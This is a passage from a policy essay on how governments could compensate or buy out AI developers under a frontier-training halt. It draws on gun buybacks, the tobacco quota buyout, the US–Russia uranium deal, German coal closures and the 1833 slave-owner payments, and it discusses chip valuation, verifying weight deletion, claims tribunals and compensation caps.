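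Frontier developers look more like the newcomer. Other people expected to go on living long before anyone trained a frontier model, and several developers have warned of the danger themselves, so they knew about it. This comparison assumes that the danger is real. If it turns out to be small, the developers will have borne a heavy loss for a precaution taken on everyone else's behalf, and the public should share that kind of loss. A company that built an ordinary data centre and rented it to a developer is closer to Hadacheck, since its buildings alone threatened nobody.

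The date of the investment also affects fairness. Michelman suggests that once a conflict becomes foreseeable, an owner should stop adding to the investment and can fairly claim only what it was worth at that moment. If that moment was in 2023, when Anthropic had very little revenue, Anthropic's claim would be tiny compared with what the company is worth now. But Michelman warns that applying this rule widely could scare investors away from useful work.

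People who buy after a clear warning have the weakest claim. Michelman imagines someone who buys scenic land while the public is debating whether to forbid building on it. The price should already reflect that risk, so the buyer has no more right to a refund than someone with a losing lottery ticket. Anthropic's new shareholders in November 2026 were in much the same position. But governments can abuse warnings. Michelman describes an official who could not stop building along a planned highway, but spent ten years reminding builders of the plan in order to keep the land cheap. Legislators who announced AI bans mainly to depress the price of data centres would be doing the same thing.

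Kaplow rejects most such appeals to fairness. He thinks it is circular to base a right to payment on people's expectations, because nobody could reasonably expect payment if the law never compensated anyone. He would also treat complaints about unfair burdens as questions about who can best bear risk. He is right about expectations, but it also matters who chose to take the risk. A founder who chose to build a dangerous system has less claim on the public than a cleaner at the data centre who had no say, even if both lose the same share of their savings. A payment to the developer would favour the founder, who owns far more of its shares, so direct help for low-paid staff and small suppliers would be fairer.

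## How could a compensation or buyback scheme work?

A government that chose to pay AI developers would have to decide what to buy, how to set the price, whether owners could refuse, and who would provide the money. Past schemes differed on these points.

| Scheme | What it bought or closed | How the government set the price | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | Self-loading rifles and some shotguns | List of values | Temporary income levy |
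| UK, from 1997 | Handguns | Flat fee, list price or individual proof of value | Taxpayers |
| New Zealand, 2019 | Most semi-automatic guns | 95%, 70% or 25% of a base price, depending on condition | Taxpayers and the state accident insurer |
| Canada, 2020–26 | About 2,500 makes and models of gun | Fixed amount for each model | Taxpayers |
| United States, 2004 | Tobacco quotas | $7 a pound for quota owners, $3 for growers | Levy on tobacco companies |
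| US purchase from Russia, 1993–2013 | 500 tonnes of weapons uranium | Negotiated, later linked to market prices | Sales of reactor fuel |
| Germany, 2020–23 | Hard-coal power plants | Auctions with a price ceiling | Taxpayers |

### Four gun buybacks

Australia's gun buyback followed a mass shooting at Port Arthur, Tasmania. Owners surrendered about 640,000 guns within a year and received A$304 million, or A$475 per gun, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). The definition of an eligible gun caused problems. The statute did not allow the federal government to pay for weapons that had been illegal before the new ban, but officials told the states that it would. At least A$7.5 million was spent on such weapons and parts, and the Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon. An AI buyback with loose definitions could similarly pay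 for chips too old for AI training.

Britain collected just over 162,000 handguns and had paid owners just over £89 million by November 1999, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament. Owners who accepted standard prices waited an average of 21 weeks for payment, while those who chose to submit individual evidence of value waited an average of 63 weeks, according to another answer in Hansard (1999). The number of guns collected was 25,000 below the police estimate, and The Independent's *Parliament* reported that MPs criticised the Home Office for not requiring police forces to keep records that would explain the gap.

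New Zealand could not tell what share of its banned guns its buyback had collected. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) counted 61,332 guns that owners had handed in or modified, at an expected cost of about NZ$120 million. But estimates of the number in the country ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, so owners might have given up nearly all of them or only a quarter. The police had records only for military-style semi-automatics, and could account for about 95% of those. The country planned a full register only after the buyback, and New Zealand Police's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty* gives 2028 as the expected completion date. A government planning to buy back chips should register them first so that it can tell how many are still missing.

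Canada's gun buyback shows the risk of delay. The government banned the first 1,500 or so gun models in May 2020 but did not open compensation to individual owners until January 2026. By June, they had declared 68,793 guns, about 41% of the government's estimate, according to parliamentary records reported in Juno News' *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock*. The same records suggest that the estimate was poor. It allowed for only about 13,400 guns held by businesses, but businesses claimed payment for 74,073.

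Canada's gun buyback ended in October 2026, but the number of guns it collected is not publicly known. On 18 November the government declined to give Parliament final totals, according to Gunn Reid's *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected*, published in a conservative outlet. About 8,600 declared guns remain uncollected in Alberta and Saskatchewan because of provincial laws, according to *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026) by the gun-control group PolySeSouvient. Only C$248.6 million of the C$742.5 million budget is for owners. Businesses had received about C$96.1 million by June, and Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* found a further C$58.4 million listed for individuals, without dates.

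### Tobacco, uranium and coal

From the 1930s, American farmers needed a quota to sell most kinds of tobacco at supported prices. Many quota owners no longer farmed and rented their quotas to people who did. Congress abolished the system in 2004 and paid owners and growers about $9.6 billion in ten annual instalments. Tobacco farming continued, and anyone could then grow as much as they liked. Paying AI developers for lost charters would likewise not improve safety unless the law also stopped frontier AI training.

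Under the uranium purchase, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, and an American company resold it as fuel for power stations. Russia earned about $17 billion over 20 years. American monitors visited the Russian plants, and instruments measured the uranium as workers diluted it. The main difficulty was that the purchasing company, which the United States privatised in 1998, had a commercial reason to buy less when market prices fell below the contract price. Russia also kept a large stockpile that the deal never covered.

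Germany used auctions to close hard-coal plants, separately from its nuclear settlement. Owners bid the payment they wanted, and the government favoured bids that saved the most carbon dioxide per euro. In the first round, in 2020, it paid €317 million to close 4.8 gigawatts, an average of about €66,000 a megawatt, below the ceiling of €165,000. Some later rounds attracted too few bids. The government pressed owners to bid by lowering the ceiling and warning that it would eventually order closures without payment. At least one plant that had won a payment to close returned to the market during the energy crisis of 2022.

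### Britain's payment to slave owners

The standard moral objection to buyouts comes from the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. Parliament gave slave owners £20 million, around 40% of a year's government spending. Commissioners used past sale prices to value enslaved people by colony and type of work. The total was about £45 million, so owners received less than half of that amount. The roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners without pay until 1838.

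Britain paid slave owners as if they had something to sell, when they owed compensation to the people they had enslaved. Defenders of the payment say that Parliament, where slave owners had many allies, would not have passed abolition without it. That may be true, but the owners did not deserve the money just because they had the power to demand it.

Training a model is not remotely comparable to enslaving a person, and developers did it openly under laws that most of the public accepted. The objection still has some force if a halt rests on the claim that developers were gambling with other people's lives. In that case it counts most heavily against compensating developers for the profits they expected, and much less against paying for chips, which have harmless uses, or for a supplier's warehouse.

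### Buying chips

Chips are the easiest AI asset to buy because officials can count them, collect them and put them to other uses. Inspectors could check a developer's declared chip count against the manufacturer's sales records, the site's electricity use and the developer's tax deductions for equipment. Developers might still hide some chips, but a large training cluster is much harder to conceal than the rifles targeted by gun buybacks.

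The cost of a buyback depends heavily on how the government values the chips. Suppose a developer paid $30,000 for a chip two years ago, and its market value has since fallen by 30% a year, to $14,700. Refunding the purchase price would pay the developer more than twice what the chip is now worth. Compensating for lost profits would require a forecast of what the chip would have earned. Paying market value is the best of these options, provided that officials use prices from just before the government announced the halt.

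New Zealand's price list is a good model. New Zealand's consultants checked whether owners could get more by dismantling guns and selling the parts. An AI scheme would need the same check for servers. Canada based its prices for business stock on what dealers might have paid in 2020 and added C$250 per gun towards handling and storage, according to a government answer on openparliament.ca. A similar allowance would suit a cloud company that had to store idle chips while waiting for officials to collect them.

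An auction could cost less than a fixed price if there were many sellers. Suppose the government wants 100,000 chips. Some owners would accept $5,000 per chip because they have no other use for them, while others want $14,000. Buying at a fixed price of $14,000 would cost $1.4 billion, but in a competitive auction the government might pay close to $500 million for the same number. If only two companies owned such chips, however, the one willing to take $5,000 could bid $13,900 and still win.

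An auction also buys only from the owners who ask the lowest prices. If safety requires every large cluster to stop training, the law must also bind owners who refuse to sell. The government might not need to buy most of the chips. It could leave them with their owners under inspection and offer to buy only those that had no lawful use or that inspectors could not monitor.

### Buying something the seller can copy

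Unlike a seller of uranium, a developer could hand over a model's weights and still keep a perfect copy. The government would therefore be paying for the absence of other copies, which nobody can prove completely.

Inspectors could go some way towards proving that every copy of a model's weights had been deleted. They could start by listing everyone who had access to the weights and everywhere the weights had been stored, including backups and cloud companies' servers, then check the list against access logs and interviews. They could then watch staff erase the files or destroy the drives. They could also search for exact copies using a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, but this would miss any copy in which even one number had been changed.

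The search would also have to cover imitations. As Musser explains, an outsider who can see only a model's inputs and outputs can train a smaller model to behave like it for far less money. A developer could do this more easily than any outsider, then delete the original and keep most of its usefulness. The purchase agreement should cover smaller models trained on the original's answers, as well as any stored answers.

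Because these checks are imperfect, the government should pay over time and be able to reclaim the money. The tobacco instalments mainly spread the cost, but instalments could also encourage honesty. Suppose the government agrees to pay $120 billion for a set of models in ten annual instalments of $12 billion. If inspectors find a hidden copy after the third, the government stops the remaining $84 billion and demands the first $36 billion back. Rewards for staff who report hidden copies would make discovery more likely. Inspectors would also have to keep checking large computing sites, since a hidden copy is far less useful to a company that cannot run it at scale.

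During a pause, storing a model would cost the government less than buying it. The developer could encrypt the weights and split the key with the government, so that neither could use the model alone. The developer would keep a valuable asset, and the government could compensate it for the delay or pay nothing. Storage would not be safe enough for a model so dangerous that one theft could cause a catastrophe.

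### Lost profits

Expected profits are the largest item a developer could claim and the hardest to justify. Before Britain's gun ban, shooting groups predicted that owners, clubs and dealers would lose up to £1 billion in equipment and business, according to The Independent's *Shooters to fight for more cash*. The government paid about £90 million for guns and equipment and refused most claims for lost trade. Australia accepted dealers' claims for lost business but did not settle how to value them until mid-1997. By the end of the scheme, dealers had lodged 480 claims and officials had processed very few.

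Germany had similar trouble with lignite, a soft brown coal, for which it negotiated payments instead of holding auctions. It agreed to pay the energy company RWE €2.6 billion to close its lignite plants early. The European Commission questioned whether Germany should pay for profits so far in the future, and didn't approve the sum until December 2023. Future profits would be even harder to estimate for an unbuilt AI model, which lacks the decades of accounts that RWE's plants had.

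The developer from the earlier example, worth $500 billion, would receive very different amounts under three possible rules. Except where noted, the amounts in the table are based on the government withdrawing the developer's existing models.

| What the government pays for | Payment | What the developer surrenders | What the developer has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned hardware | $80 billion | All its chips and data centres | $80 billion in cash, plus $120 billion of models if the law exempts them |
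| Hardware and existing models | $200 billion | The hardware and every copy of the weights | $200 billion in cash |
| All lost value | $420 billion | Every copy of the weights, but no hardware | $420 billion in cash and $80 billion of hardware |

The hardware rule hardly compensates the developer for the halt, since the developer exchanges $80 billion of equipment for $80 billion of cash. It does protect the owner from having to sell in a glut. If the government later resold the equipment for half what it paid, its net cost would be $40 billion. Lenders with a claim on the chips would be paid first. A developer that rented its chips would receive nothing under this rule, however much it still owed its suppliers.

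Paying for existing models as well adds $120 billion for files that the government would want to destroy. The full-value rule leaves shareholders as rich as they were before the halt and costs about $3,150 per American household for one company. This estimate assumes that the hardware keeps its price. If the hardware lost half its value, the developer could claim another $40 billion.

A sensible scheme would offer market value for hardware it needs to remove and a smaller reward for verified deletion of model weights. It would pay nothing for models that have not yet been built. It could also cover reasonable fees for cancelling construction and supply contracts, without paying the supplier's expected profit.

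A levy could shift some of the cost away from taxpayers. The tobacco companies that funded the quota buyout could expect cheaper tobacco once quotas ended. Owners of exempt AI models would also gain from a halt, and a levy on revenue from those models could recover part of that gain. A 5% levy would raise $80 billion over ten years from an industry with $160 billion of lawful annual revenue. If the government withdrew the models too, much of that revenue would disappear and taxpayers would probably have to pay.

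New Zealand drew on a third source of money, its accident insurer, which put NZ$20 million into the gun buyback because it expected to save NZ$1.76 in injury claims for every dollar, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Costs and funding of the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*. No AI insurer has comparable injury records to calculate such a saving.

### A claims tribunal

A specialist tribunal could settle most claims faster than the Court of Federal Claims. Owners would register their assets by a deadline and receive an offer based on a published price list. Anyone who disagreed with the offer could submit evidence to independent valuers, as British gun owners did, and then appeal to a court. The tribunal would need the power to check for inflated invoices between developers and suppliers that own shares in them.

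Building an arbitration process into the law would make the halt itself safer in court. Musser argues that a process like the one in *Monsanto* makes judges unlikely to strike down a whole statute and less likely to second-guess the arbitrator's figure. He was writing about laws that force companies to disclose trade secrets, but his reasoning applies at least as well to a halt, which would affect many more kinds of property.

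The tribunal would reduce lawsuits most if owners had to give up their right to sue when they accepted payment. Congress set this condition for the fund it created for victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks. About 97% of the families of people killed accepted, and the fund paid out roughly $7 billion. Developers are more willing than bereaved families to wait through a long lawsuit, but they would also compare the payment with what they expected to win in court. If a company thinks it has a 20% chance of winning $120 billion for its withdrawn models, its claim has an expected value of $24 billion before legal costs and interest. An immediate offer of $30 billion might settle it. Foreign shareholders with treaty rights would have to sign their own waivers.

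Payment should also depend on compliance with the halt. A developer that trained in secret would lose its payment and face the ordinary penalties. A developer could refuse the money and sue, but it would still have to stop training. Canada applied a similar rule to firearm owners, who could choose whether to join its compensation programme but had to obey the ban either way (Public Safety Canada, *Government of Canada opens the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program*, 2026).

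### Would a cap bind the courts?

Congress could cap a scheme's total cost, but it would have to decide what to do if valid claims exceeded the cap. Canada promised to process claims mainly in the order they arrived, while money lasted. That rewards speed and could leave a company that complied a week late with nothing. The slave-compensation commissioners divided a fixed sum in proportion to value, which is fairer between claimants. With a cap of $200 billion and valid claims of $400 billion, each owner would receive half of its claim. Owners would also have a reason to inflate their own claims and to challenge inflated claims from rivals.

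A cap on compensation would bind American courts if the halt took no property in the constitutional sense, because the payment would then be a gift from Congress. It would also normally bind an owner who had accepted payment and waived the right to sue. But a court that found a taking could award more than the cap. In *Monongahela Navigation v. United States* (1893), Congress had authorised the purchase of a company's lock and dam but excluded the company's right to collect tolls from the price. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for that right too, because courts decide what compensation is just.

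Congress can still pay a capped sum first and leave owners to sue for more. In the 1970s it transferred the assets of bankrupt railways to a new company, Conrail, and gave the owners securities of uncertain value in return. The Supreme Court upheld the plan in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974) because the owners could sue the government for any shortfall. The Penn Central railway later settled its claim for about $2.1 billion. If Congress capped payments under an AI scheme, the government might therefore still have to pay more than the cap.

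A clearly worded cap on compensation would bind British courts, but not the European Court of Human Rights. In the EU, a cap that is too low could put the halt itself at risk.

Lawsuits over a ban can also outlast the buyback. Canada's Supreme Court is not expected to rule on the 2020 gun ban until 2027. According to Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026), the government extended the amnesty until 90 days after the ruling but did not extend the offer of payment. Owners therefore had to give up their guns before they knew whether the ban was lawful, or risk getting no compensation. An AI scheme could avoid this by accepting sealed model weights as compliance while the main legal challenges continue, and requiring deletion only if they fail.
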